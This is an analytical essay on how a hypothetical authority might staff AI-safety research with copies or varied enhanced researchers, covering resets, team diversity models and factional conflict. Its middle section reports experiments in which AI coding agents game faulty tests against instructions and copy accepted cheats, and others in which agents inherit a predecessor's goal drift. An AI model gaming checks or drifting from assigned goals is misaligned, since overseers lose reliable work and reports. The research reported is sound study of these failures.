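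The authority could delete the argument from the notes, but someone would first have to recognise it, and deleting it might remove sound work too. The next copy could also rediscover the argument, since the template and the problem would be the same.

The conclusion might also be correct. A copy that spots a real danger in the authority's favourite design could seem to have drifted, and a reset would erase the warning. An authority that wanted approval could also restart copies until one agreed. If small differences between sessions gave each fresh copy an independent 10% chance of approving an unsafe design, 22 attempts would produce at least one approval about 90% of the time. An independent body should therefore record every session and its result.

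Experiments on AI agents provide some evidence of what resets can and cannot undo. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely produced the answers the tests expected. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program pass.

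In the team experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier programs, each automatically labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests or "rejected" if it failed.

| What gpt-5.6-luna agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A team record that was still empty | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
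| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and none of the work carried a label. One agent in each network was told to cheat. The share of the others who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 20% if the same cheat had no label.

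To test whether the cheating persisted, Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. Switching to a fresh agent therefore removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat.

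It did not remove the 32%. Vaid traced much of this cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 who had not read it. Every fresh agent reads the same instructions and is just as likely to cheat. A reset can't correct behaviour that comes from the task and the template together, so the authority would have to change one of them.

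How much the notes contain also matters. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, asked AI agents to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Recent models kept to the goal over 30 rounds, but when they took over from a weaker model that had drifted and received its full record, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The authority would therefore do better to pass on short factual notes than complete transcripts, but on a difficult research problem the next copy may need the whole line of reasoning.

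### What carries over to people

The percentages don't carry over to people, because companies train language models to produce work that evaluators approve of, while an emulated researcher would have a lifetime of other reasons for following a rule. Vaid also used only one kind of task. Many of the agents may have taken the accepted label as permission, which would mean they misunderstood the rules and their aims had not changed. Vaid found some support for this inside a small open model. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission to cheat, the model's internal activity measured 0.49 when it was shown an accepted cheat. The cheating in the large networks also stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 followed the rule.

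Social influence affects people as well as machines. Vaid cites earlier research showing that people break rules more often after they see signs that others have. The argument about resets also does not depend on how language models work, because any copy that starts in the same state and meets the same problem is likely to respond in much the same way.

The experiments also suggest that Shulman's testers should observe a template's copies working in groups, with some colleagues who break the rules and get away with it. In isolation, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time, but this rose to 94% after a single cheat by a teammate was accepted. Someone who had tested it only in isolation could not have predicted the increase.

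Templates may differ enormously. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the setting, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. If the authority relies on one template, all twenty of its researchers could be as steady as Claude Opus 5.5 was in those 84 cases, or as easily led as gpt-5.6-luna.

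## Whether a varied team finds more than copies of the best researcher

Even if all the copies of a researcher stay loyal, a shared blind spot may keep them from a solution that a less gifted colleague would notice. But the authority gives up some ability whenever it replaces a copy of its best researcher with somebody else. Most research on this trade-off concerns people who think differently but want the same thing, so the authority needs to know whether it can vary how its researchers think without also varying their values.

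### Different methods and different aims

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) distinguishes between a person's perspective, which is how they represent a problem, and their heuristics, which are how they search for a solution. For example, an engineer may picture an AI system as connected components, while an economist pictures it as an employee with incentives. Two engineers with the same picture may still look for faults in different ways. People who differ in nationality, age or training may also think differently in these ways, but they don't always.

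Everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees about which of two solutions is better, so a mixed group's advantage comes entirely from its members' different methods. As Page explains in *Making the Difference*, tools used together can solve problems that they can't solve separately. This differs from the benefit of averaging, which is how a portfolio of investments reduces risk.

In real people, methods and aims are partly connected. Gyngell and Easteal expect that people who enhance different abilities may also acquire different values. Some differences in method also depend on values. For example, a researcher who cares about animals is more likely to notice that a design would harm them.

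But the connection between thinking style and values seems weak enough to leave the selectors plenty of choice. Suppose a style of thinking correlated with some value at 0.3, about as strongly as any personality trait does with a political attitude. If the authority accepted only people who held that value to exactly the same degree, 91% of the variance in thinking style would remain. At a correlation of 0.6, 64% would remain. These figures assume a linear relationship and describe people before enhancement, and enhancement might strengthen the connection.

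### The search on a circle

Hong and Page simulated a search among 2,000 points on a circle. Each point is a possible solution, and its value is a random number between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. Suppose the solver (1, 4, 11) starts at point 500. It checks the point one ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks four points ahead of its current position, then eleven, then one again, moving whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value.

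Two solvers count as different if their lists differ, even only in the order of the numbers, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 solvers. A solver's ability is the average value of its stopping points over all 2,000 starting points. Solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none can improve on the current point.

In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best solvers averaged 87.1 individually, compared with 85.6 for ten chosen at random. As groups, however, the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten scored 94.7. Averages over 50 runs showed the same pattern:

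| Group size and longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Twenty solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Ten solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The best solvers did worse as a group because they were too similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* and found circles on which all nine of the best solvers shared two of their three numbers. These solvers tended to get stuck at the same points.

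Copies of the single best solver would do much worse still. A second copy would start where the first had stopped, try the same three steps and find no improvement. Any number of copies would score 87.3 in the typical run, over seven points below the random group. But the best of the 1,320 solvers scored only three points above the worst. Choosing at random therefore sacrificed very little ability, although it may sacrifice more among the authority's candidates, who may differ far more.

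### The theorem and a small example

Hong and Page also proved a theorem about groups of this kind. It has four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can make progress.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Suppose one group is drawn at random from the solvers, with repeats allowed. If the group is large enough, it will almost certainly include, for every sticking point, someone who can make progress from it, and such a group always reaches the best solution. A second group is made up of the best members of a much larger pool drawn the same way. The top scorer will appear in that pool so many times that the second group will consist entirely of its copies. Copies all get stuck at the same points, so the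 random group does better.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that satisfies these assumptions. Suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are trying to improve an AI design. There are four possible designs, and each researcher can make only the changes in the table.

| Current design | Value | Ana's result | Ben's result | Cleo's result |
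|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all four starting designs are equally likely, Ana's results average 0.75, and Ben's and Cleo's each average about 0.69. An authority that ranked people by individual ability would copy Ana. But if the team starts from design a, twenty copies of Ana will reach b and stop. If one copy of Ana works with Ben instead, Ana improves a to b, Ben improves b to c, and Ana improves c to d.

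Cleo has the same score as Ben but would add nothing to a team with Ana, because Cleo gets stuck everywhere that Ana does. Hong and Page conclude that how differently a candidate thinks from the rest of the team may matter more than the candidate's own test score. Without Ana, Ben and Cleo would average 0.81, which is better than any number of copies of Ana would do, although Romaniega says that a group without the best solver can't win in this example. Ben and Cleo would still never reach d unless they started there.

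### Thompson's criticism

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, because one researcher may then change design b to c and another change c back to b without either improving anything. Page answered that the counterexample violated a condition in his book, but Romaniega points out that the condition is worded differently in the book and does not fix the problem. Assuming that no two solutions have equal values does fix it.

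The charge that the theorem is trivial is more serious. Thompson illustrates it with six solvers, one for each face of a die, where each roll picks a solver. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six. After 10,000 rolls, the best fifty solvers picked will almost certainly all be copies of number one, the best solver. The theorem therefore compares everybody with one person, after assuming that everybody together always succeeds and that no single person does. Thompson objects that an employer could apply it only by making many clones of the job applicants.

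This objection has less force for an authority with a working emulation, which could realistically make copies. A related objection still applies, because the theorem requires that a group of copies do no better than one copy, but real copies could divide up the work. Thompson notes that ten copies of an algorithm might paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. Romaniega asks whether someone with a very hard mathematical problem would rather have the mathematician Terence Tao or a hundred Terence Taos. In the model the choice makes no difference, which is implausible.

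Twenty copies of Ana could investigate twenty parts of a design at once, and might finish years earlier than she would alone. But if Ana always overlooks a certain kind of flaw, each copy would probably overlook it in its own part. The time saved would help the copies find such flaws only if it let them learn a new method.

Thompson also doubted that diversity explained the simulation's results. She built groups of ten whose members were as different as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation illustrated the well-known benefits of randomness in algorithms.

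Grim and colleagues gave a better explanation, which is that a group's performance depends on how many different step lengths its members have between them. They built groups whose members repeated as few step lengths as possible, and these groups beat random ones in every setting they tested. The two results may conflict because the groups were diverse in different ways. Under Hong and Page's measure, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different because no number is in the same position, even though both solvers use the same three step lengths. By that measure, ten solvers could be maximally diverse with only ten step lengths between them, whereas ten random solvers choosing from twenty lengths would have about sixteen on average.

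The authority could make the same mistake by recruiting people who describe their work differently but use the same methods. It would do better to ask what each candidate can find that the rest of the team can't.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found a less impressive reason for the random groups' success. In nearly half of their runs with the original settings, the random group's members together had all twelve possible steps. The group won by trying every possible step, which no team of twenty could do on a real research problem.

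Mayo-Wilson draws the modest conclusion from the model that picking the best individuals does not by definition produce the best team. This conclusion survives the criticism, since the example of Ana and Ben is enough to demonstrate it. How often a mixed team wins depends on the kind of problem it faces.

### When ability beats variety

In the original simulation, a solver's score on a circle reflects mostly luck rather than ability, because the values are random. Grim and colleagues found that solvers' scores on two such circles correlated at only 0.16. A real expert, by contrast, should do well on new problems of the same kind.

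They therefore made the circles smoother. They gave random values only to points some distance apart and filled the gaps with slopes, so that good solutions tended to have good neighbours. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89. With steps of up to 12, groups of the best solvers began to beat random groups once the random values were more than about four points apart on average. The advantage was consistent but small. In one setting, the groups of the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random groups 0.756.

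The random groups did better again when solvers could choose from a wider range of steps. With random values eight points apart on average, the best solvers won if the longest step was 12, but the random groups won if it was 24 or more. As a rough rule, random groups did better when the longest step was at least three times the average distance between random values. When there are more methods to choose from, similar experts leave more of them untried.

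Groups that mixed experts with random members often did better than groups of only one kind. When nine solvers took turns on the smoother circles, the best groups had seven or eight experts and one or two random members. Grim and colleagues also tried a tournament, in which all members search at the same time and then start again from the best point anyone has found. In the tournament, three or four experts among nine were enough, and adding more made the group worse. The authority could therefore give several of its places to the most able researchers and the rest to others.

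Reijula and Kuorikoski let ability matter in another way, by adding a rising staircase of values that solvers could climb only with the right combination of steps. Groups of the best solvers did better when the group was small and the staircase needed few different steps, while random groups did slightly better when the group was large and the staircase needed many. In another of Hong and Page's models, where a solution is a string of yes-or-no choices, Reijula and Kuorikoski found no consistent difference between the two kinds of group. They still think variety probably helps people solve problems, but they don't think these models are reliable evidence of when it beats ability.

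All these simulations assume that no member makes the group's solution worse. Romaniega dropped this assumption and proved an opposite theorem, in which members can disagree and block progress. A varied group with slightly less ability then does worse than a more uniform group whose members all make constructive changes. Romaniega claims only that the theorem's assumptions are at least as plausible as Hong and Page's, not that it describes society. The danger is still real for the authority, because a member who persuades the others to abandon a sound design can set the team back more than a missing method would.

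Designing safe AI probably resembles the smoother circles in some respects, because skill in mathematics and engineering carries over from one problem to the next. But nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent AI, so the authority can't rank candidates by their success at the task. It also doesn't know which methods will matter. Both are reasons not to fill every place with copies of the person who scores best on existing tests.

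### The case for preserving variety under enhancement

Gyngell and Easteal use Hong and Page's work to argue that society should promote cognitive enhancement in ways that increase variety. They imagine possible solutions as a landscape where higher ground represents better solutions. Someone designing an electricity network may mistake a small hill for the highest peak because their way of thinking hides the design's flaws. Similar colleagues will probably make the same mistake. Gyngell and Easteal expect different people to be drawn to different hills, so a varied group is more likely to agree only on the highest peak.

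This last step claims too much. In Hong and Page's simulation, even a group of all the solvers can get stuck. Thompson points out that with steps of up to 20, no solver can leave the second-best point unless the best point is within the next 20. On a circle of 2,000 random points, the best point is that close only about 1% of the time. If twenty researchers with very different methods agree on a design, they have ruled out the faults that their methods can detect, but the design may still have faults that none of those methods can detect.

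Gyngell and Easteal's other argument, which does not depend on Hong and Page, is that people become more productive when they specialise and that different jobs need different mental skills. An air traffic controller and a mathematics professor would benefit from different enhancements. The authority's project would likewise need some people to invent designs, others to check proofs and others to run experiments.

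Anomaly and colleagues cite Hong and Page for the claim that a varied group is often better at complex problems than the same number of very bright people who think alike. They quote the conservative writer William Buckley, who said he would rather be governed by the first 400 people in the Boston telephone directory than by Harvard's faculty. Hong and Page's results don't support so strong a preference, because their random solvers were almost as able as the best ones and could never make the group's answer worse.

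Anomaly and colleagues also argue that differences in political temperament can help a society. Liberals tend to be more willing to try new arrangements, while conservatives tend to slow down changes that may be dangerous. A safety project could benefit from both tendencies, although including both introduces differences in values, which the Hong and Page model leaves out.

Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so there is no reason to think it has produced the best mix of minds for solving modern problems. Parents acting separately may not produce a good mix either, for example if most choose extraversion. Anomaly and colleagues favour a few simple rules that apply to everyone, because officials would probably manage the details badly. They do not conclude that the state should forbid parents to choose their children's traits.

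The authority faces an easier version of this problem because it chooses the whole team. It may also not have to give up much ability to get variety. If a treatment makes any suitable researcher far more capable, their original ability matters less, and the authority can enhance twenty able people who use different methods. The argument for variety is weaker if enhancement only multiplies existing talent, because the best researcher would then pull even further ahead.

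### Evidence from real teams

In ordinary workplaces, more varied teams perform only slightly better. A 2024 meta-analysis by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues combined more than 2,600 results from 615 reports. It covered demographic differences, such as age and gender; job-related differences, such as education and professional background; and cognitive differences, such as ways of thinking. All three correlated positively with team performance on average, but each average correlation was below 0.1.

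Even a correlation of 0.1 is weak. Differences in variety would account for 1% of the differences in performance. A team with more variety than average would have about a 53% chance of performing better than average, compared with 47% for a team with less.

One reason may be that variety causes problems that the simulations leave out. Hong and Page acknowledge that groups whose members have different backgrounds often have more conflict, more trouble communicating, and less trust and respect. They suggest that firms hire people who represent problems in similar ways but search for solutions differently, so that they can understand one another's ideas. The authority could ask all twenty researchers to write their designs in a common notation and let each researcher test the designs in their own way.

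Gyngell and Easteal propose a more speculative remedy, combining cognitive enhancement with treatments that increase empathy. These treatments might make a group better at solving problems, without making anyone more intelligent, by helping people with very different minds cooperate. A common notation is much easier to try first.

These results are stronger evidence against expecting much from ordinary diversity than they are in favour of copies. Even a very uniform team of engineers has members with different memories, habits and gaps in their knowledge. The meta-analysis compares such teams with somewhat more varied ones, so a small effect within this normal range can't establish what would happen if the authority removed all initial differences.

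### Drawing many answers from one mind

AI models offer some evidence about that extreme case, because a user can ask the same model a question repeatedly. The answers vary because models usually choose their words partly at random. In the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions that have many reasonable answers. They found that a single model kept repeating similar ideas in different words, and that different models also gave strikingly similar responses.

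Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published in 2025 by Kim, Garg and colleagues, covered more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Several of Ron and colleagues' coding agents made the same geometrical mistake, which fits this pattern.

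Human researchers probably differ more than these models, since developers train the models on much of the same text with similar methods. But the models still give us reason not to assume that the most accurate candidates will make independent mistakes.

The benefit of repeated attempts depends on why the earlier ones failed. Suppose solving the problem requires a particular idea, and there is a 50% chance that a given researcher's way of thinking could ever produce it. If it could, each attempt has a 20% chance of success. A single attempt by any researcher therefore has a 10% chance of success. The table compares copies of one researcher with people whose ways of thinking are independent.

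| Attempts | Copies of one researcher | Different researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 34% | 41% |
| 20 | 49% | 88% |
| 100 | 50% | more than 99.9% |

Copies do almost as well as different people for the first few attempts, because bad luck is still a likely reason for failure. After twenty failures, the researcher almost certainly can't produce the idea, and more copies are nearly useless. But if the best researcher's way of thinking had a 90% chance of being able to produce the idea, twenty copies would succeed 89% of the time and slightly outperform the varied team. So an exceptional researcher can be worth copying, but only if they can produce a wider range of ideas, since someone who only works faster would reach the same limit sooner.

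The authority could widen that range by training copies differently. One copy might study computer security for several years while another studied economics, which would give them different knowledge and perhaps different methods. The authority would then have to give up the frequent resets that limit drift, because resets also erase what copies learn. It could also copy several people. If the project could run a hundred emulations, five copies of each of twenty researchers would succeed more than 99.9% of the time in this example, compared with 50% for a hundred copies of one researcher.

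## When different values become factions

A varied cohort has an advantage over copies only while its members work together, and people who want different things may stop cooperating. A faction is a bloc within the cohort that shares aims and acts together against other blocs. Different values don't always produce factions. A researcher who cares most about animals and one who cares most about future generations may support the same design for safe AI. Conflict is more likely if the blocs have incompatible aims, if one of them is large enough to win, if they hide their strength from one another, and if they can't rely on one another's promises.

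### Why people fight when a deal would be cheaper

Incompatible aims don't fully explain a fight, because both sides lose something by fighting that a deal would save. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight for it, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

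More generally, suppose side A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would impose losses of a on side A and b on side B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer a peaceful split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Such a range always exists if fighting imposes losses, the sides can divide the prize, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

Factions in the cohort could fight for control over whether and how AI development resumes. One faction might try to expel the other, lock it out of the computers or persuade the authority to dismiss it. The harm would include lost colleagues and years of delay.

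Some prizes are hard to divide. For example, the researchers either start an AI system or don't. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because opponents can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Two factions could similarly agree to delay a launch in return for more safety tests. But if one faction expects the launch to kill everyone, the other can't offer anything that would make up for it.

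A bloc also needs some chance of winning. If a decision takes eleven votes, a bloc of three has to find allies, and its opponents on one question may be its allies on the next. Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, report a similar argument by the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who expected the worst ethnic conflicts in countries where a majority that can win every election faces a substantial minority. In a cohort split twelve to eight, the eight would lose every vote and have little reason to respect the rules. If decisions took sixteen votes, the twelve would need at least four of the eight to support them.

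Even when a good deal exists, the sides may miss it because they disagree about who would win. If both people in Fearon's example are certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. Comparing evidence may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A side can also lose an advantage by revealing it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not have corrected the Russians' mistake without giving away how it planned to fight.

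Enhanced people might misjudge one another even more, because nobody would have much experience with their abilities. A faction that had discovered a weakness in the project's computer security would lose its advantage by mentioning it.

### Promises that fail when power shifts

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but at least one would later have a reason to break the deal. This can happen even if they understand each other perfectly and neither's aims change.

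Suppose two factions are equally strong today, but a new treatment will raise the first faction's chance of winning a showdown from 50% to 90% next year. Let a year of full control be worth 1. If each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, permanent control is worth 10. A showdown reduces each faction's payoff by 1.

If the second faction fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a fight next year will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the first faction will no longer need to offer it anything. The most it can get by waiting is full control this year, which is worth 1, so it fights now. Both factions would have preferred to share control equally and permanently, which is worth 5 to each, but nothing would have made the first faction keep sharing once it was stronger.

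Fearon's general condition for such a fight is:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

δ is the weight on next year relative to this year, p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the harm a fight does to the declining side. In the example, the left side of the inequality is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

The second faction's choice depends heavily on the speed of the change. If the first faction's chance rises by five percentage points a year, it still reaches 90% after eight years, but the second faction never gains by fighting. In the first year, fighting is worth 4, as before. Waiting can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, because the second faction will still be strong enough next year to demand a fair share. By the same comparison, waiting is better in every later year too.

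Rapid enhancement is therefore dangerous if it reaches some people before others. If an authority enhanced ten researchers this year and the other ten next year, the second group could have a reason to resist immediately. If everyone gained equally and at the same time, the balance between the factions would not change. But the same treatment may work better on some people than on others, so small steps are safer than large ones.

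Factions also can't easily make peace by giving up something that would make their rivals stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Factions in the cohort would face the same difficulty over access to the next treatment or the fastest computers.

Fearon points out that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or letting its rivals gain too. A faction could likewise share a treatment with its opponents. The authority can also enforce agreements, as courts do between citizens, but only while it remains stronger than the factions. If enhanced people learned to outmanoeuvre it, their promises would be no more reliable than promises between states are.

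### Fractionalization and polarization

Researchers who study conflict use two different measures of how divided a population is. Let nᵢ be the share of people who belong to bloc i. Fractionalization is the probability that two people drawn at random belong to different blocs:

F = Σ nᵢ(1 − nᵢ)

It rises as a population splits into more and smaller blocs, and it ignores how far apart they are.

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a measure of polarization in 1994. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, give its general form:

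P = K Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ^(1 + α) nⱼ dᵢⱼ

The distance dᵢⱼ describes how far apart blocs i and j are, and K only sets the scale. The exponent α determines how much it matters that people have many allies. If α were 0, the formula would simply add up the distances between people, as the Gini coefficient does for incomes. Setting α and K to 1 squares each bloc's share, so that people in large blocs count for more. If all blocs are also equally far apart, with a distance of 1, the formula becomes:

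P = Σ nᵢ²(1 − nᵢ)

Two equal blocs then score 2 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.25, and ten equal blocs score 10 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.09. Fractionalization is 0.5 with two blocs and 0.9 with ten.

| How twenty people divide | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocs of ten | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Five blocs of four | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Ten blocs of two | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Twenty people with no allies | 0.95 | 0.05 |
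| Nineteen people against one | 0.10 | 0.05 |

More variety can therefore mean less polarization. An authority worried about factions has more reason to avoid two large camps than to avoid variety.

However, the result depends on how the selectors draw the blocs. Suppose the cohort contains two people from each of ten countries, and that the researchers from five countries want to build AI soon while those from the other five never want to build it. Polarization is 0.09 if the selectors treat the countries as ten equally distant blocs, but 0.25 if they treat the two camps as the blocs.

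### Ethnic divisions and civil war

Economists and political scientists have compared both measures with the record of civil wars. Fearon and Laitin studied 161 countries between 1945 and 1999 and counted 122 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people. They estimated how a country's characteristics affected the chance of a war starting in a given year. More ethnically diverse countries had more wars, but the relationship disappeared once they took income into account. An ethnically diverse but fairly rich country had about a 5% chance of civil war in the next five years, compared with nearly 18% for a poor country with little diversity.

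They also tested Horowitz's prediction by looking at countries in which the largest ethnic group made up at least 49% of the population and the second largest at least 8%. These countries were no more likely than others to have a civil war. Fearon and Laitin concluded that grievances are too common to explain where wars start, and that rebels mainly need conditions that let a small armed group survive, such as a weak state and rough terrain.

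Montalvo and Reynal-Querol reached a different conclusion by measuring polarization directly. They studied 138 countries from 1960 to 1999 and recorded whether each country had a civil war in each five-year period. Fractionalization had no significant effect, but polarization did. Raising polarization one standard deviation above its average increased the probability of civil war by 67%.

Guatemala shows how the measures differ. Its population was 55% Ladino and 42% Maya, with small groups making up the rest. Its fractionalization was a moderate 0.52, but its polarization was 0.96 on Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's scale, which multiplies P by four so that two equal groups score 1.

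In a comment on *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, Schneider and Wiesehomeier objected that this method counts a long war again in every period. When they counted only the start of each civil war, the effect of polarization was no longer significant. But in a larger set of countries, polarization predicted the start of smaller conflicts, with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. Polarization might therefore prolong wars more than it starts them, although the two results could also differ because large wars are rarer.

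Schneider and Wiesehomeier also showed that polarization scores depend heavily on how groups are defined. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol treated Protestants and Catholics as one religious group, which gave the United Kingdom a religious polarization score of 0.14 despite the conflict in Northern Ireland. Counting them separately, along with other changes, raised the score to 0.55. Peru's score fell from 0.88 to 0.36.

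Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, found that polarization and fractionalization both matter for conflict. They studied 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, used differences between languages to estimate the distances between groups, and counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. With other factors held at their averages, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raised the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%, and the same move in fractionalization raised it from about 12% to 25%.

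They explain this with a theory about what the winners gain. A public prize, such as political power or religious dominance, is worth as much to each winner however many winners there are, and the losers have to live with the result. Winners have to divide a private prize, such as oil revenue, so a small group gains more per person. If members care about their allies' gains as much as their own, the theory predicts:

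intensity of conflict ≈ wP + (1 − w)F

where w is the public share of the prize. Esteban and colleagues tested this by treating autocracy as a sign of public prizes and oil reserves as a sign of private ones. As predicted, polarization mattered more where prizes were more public, and fractionalization mattered more where they were more private.

Control over advanced AI would be largely a public prize, because everyone would have to live with the winner's decision. But the researchers would also compete for money, credit and promotion. If blocs are equal in size and equally distant from each other, the formula predicts less conflict among ten than between two only when the public share of the prize is above about 71%. The authority could therefore strengthen the case for variety by paying everyone equally and sharing credit. It could also limit what a winning faction can impose on the others,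 which would reduce the value of winning.

Esteban and Ray (2008), in *Polarization, Fractionalization and Conflict*, explain the varied findings by separating whether conflict occurs from how severe it becomes. Polarization's effect on severity is still disputed. Schneider and Wiesehomeier cite a study by Bethany Lacina in which polarized societies had less severe civil wars, measured by battle deaths.

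### Teams that split along several lines

Research on workplace teams is closer to the authority's situation. A faultline is a division where several differences coincide. Suppose ten of the twenty researchers are engineers and ten are philosophers, and ten come from each of two countries. If all the engineers come from one country, each researcher has nine colleagues who share both characteristics and ten who share neither. If half of each profession comes from each country, each researcher shares at least one characteristic with fourteen colleagues and neither with the other five.

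Polarization captures some of this. If each difference adds 0.5 to the distance between two people, the team with the faultline scores 0.25 and the mixed team scores 0.125, even though both teams have the same numbers of engineers, philosophers and people from each country.

Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues (2024) combined 168 studies covering 24,953 teams in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*. Teams with dormant faultlines, where members' differences coincide but they may not yet think of themselves as separate groups, had more conflict. Dormant faultlines were not directly linked to worse performance or lower satisfaction, however. The harm depended on whether the faultline became active and the team divided into subgroups. This suggests that the authority can still address a faultline after choosing the team, for example by putting engineers and philosophers on the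 same tasks.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011), can't provide independent support because it has been retracted. It also shares two authors with the 2024 analysis.

Faultlines usually concern characteristics such as age, gender and profession, which are poor indicators of values. An engineer may agree with a philosopher and disagree with another engineer about whether humanity should ever build superintelligent AI.

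Evidence from civil wars and workplace teams doesn't transfer well to a few dozen enhanced people. Civil wars depend on weapons, recruits and places to hide, and most people are born into their ethnic group. But the authority can choose its researchers and keep weapons away from them. Ordinary employees can leave a team they dislike, and they rarely compete for a prize that affects the whole world. Enhancement might also create new blocs that the selectors could not have measured beforehand.

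In a small group, the measures can also fail to show the change that matters most. If one person in an eleven-to-nine majority changes sides, the group is tied and the former majority loses control under majority rule, yet polarization rises only from 0.2475 to 0.25. The authority can use the measures to detect two large camps, but not to estimate how likely they are to fight.

### Moral enhancement as a remedy

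The empathy treatments that Gyngell and Easteal propose might also keep factions from forming. People already find it easier to empathise with their family and community than with people from other cultures, and Gyngell and Easteal think giving people different enhancements may make cooperation harder still. They cite evidence that oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray, increases empathy and makes it easier to judge what others are thinking.

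This proposal avoids Harris's objection that moral enhancement would have to reach every potential mass murderer, because cooperation can improve even if some people refuse treatment. In a cohort of twenty, it may be enough for several members of each bloc to become better at understanding the other.

Better insight into what the others are thinking may help factions find a deal if they have misjudged each other's strength or determination, but it doesn't solve a commitment problem, in which they already understand each other. The second faction in the earlier example knows exactly why the first will break its promise. To solve this problem, a treatment would have to make people keep promises after they no longer needed to, and make others confident that it had worked.

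Empathy can also be selective. In Esteban and colleagues' theory, conflict intensifies as members care more about others in their own group, because they then contribute more to the group's fight. For two equal blocs of ten competing for a public prize, the predicted intensity nearly doubles if members go from valuing their allies' gains half as much as their own to valuing them equally. A drug that strengthened attachment to close colleagues, but not to opponents, could therefore make conflict between factions worse.

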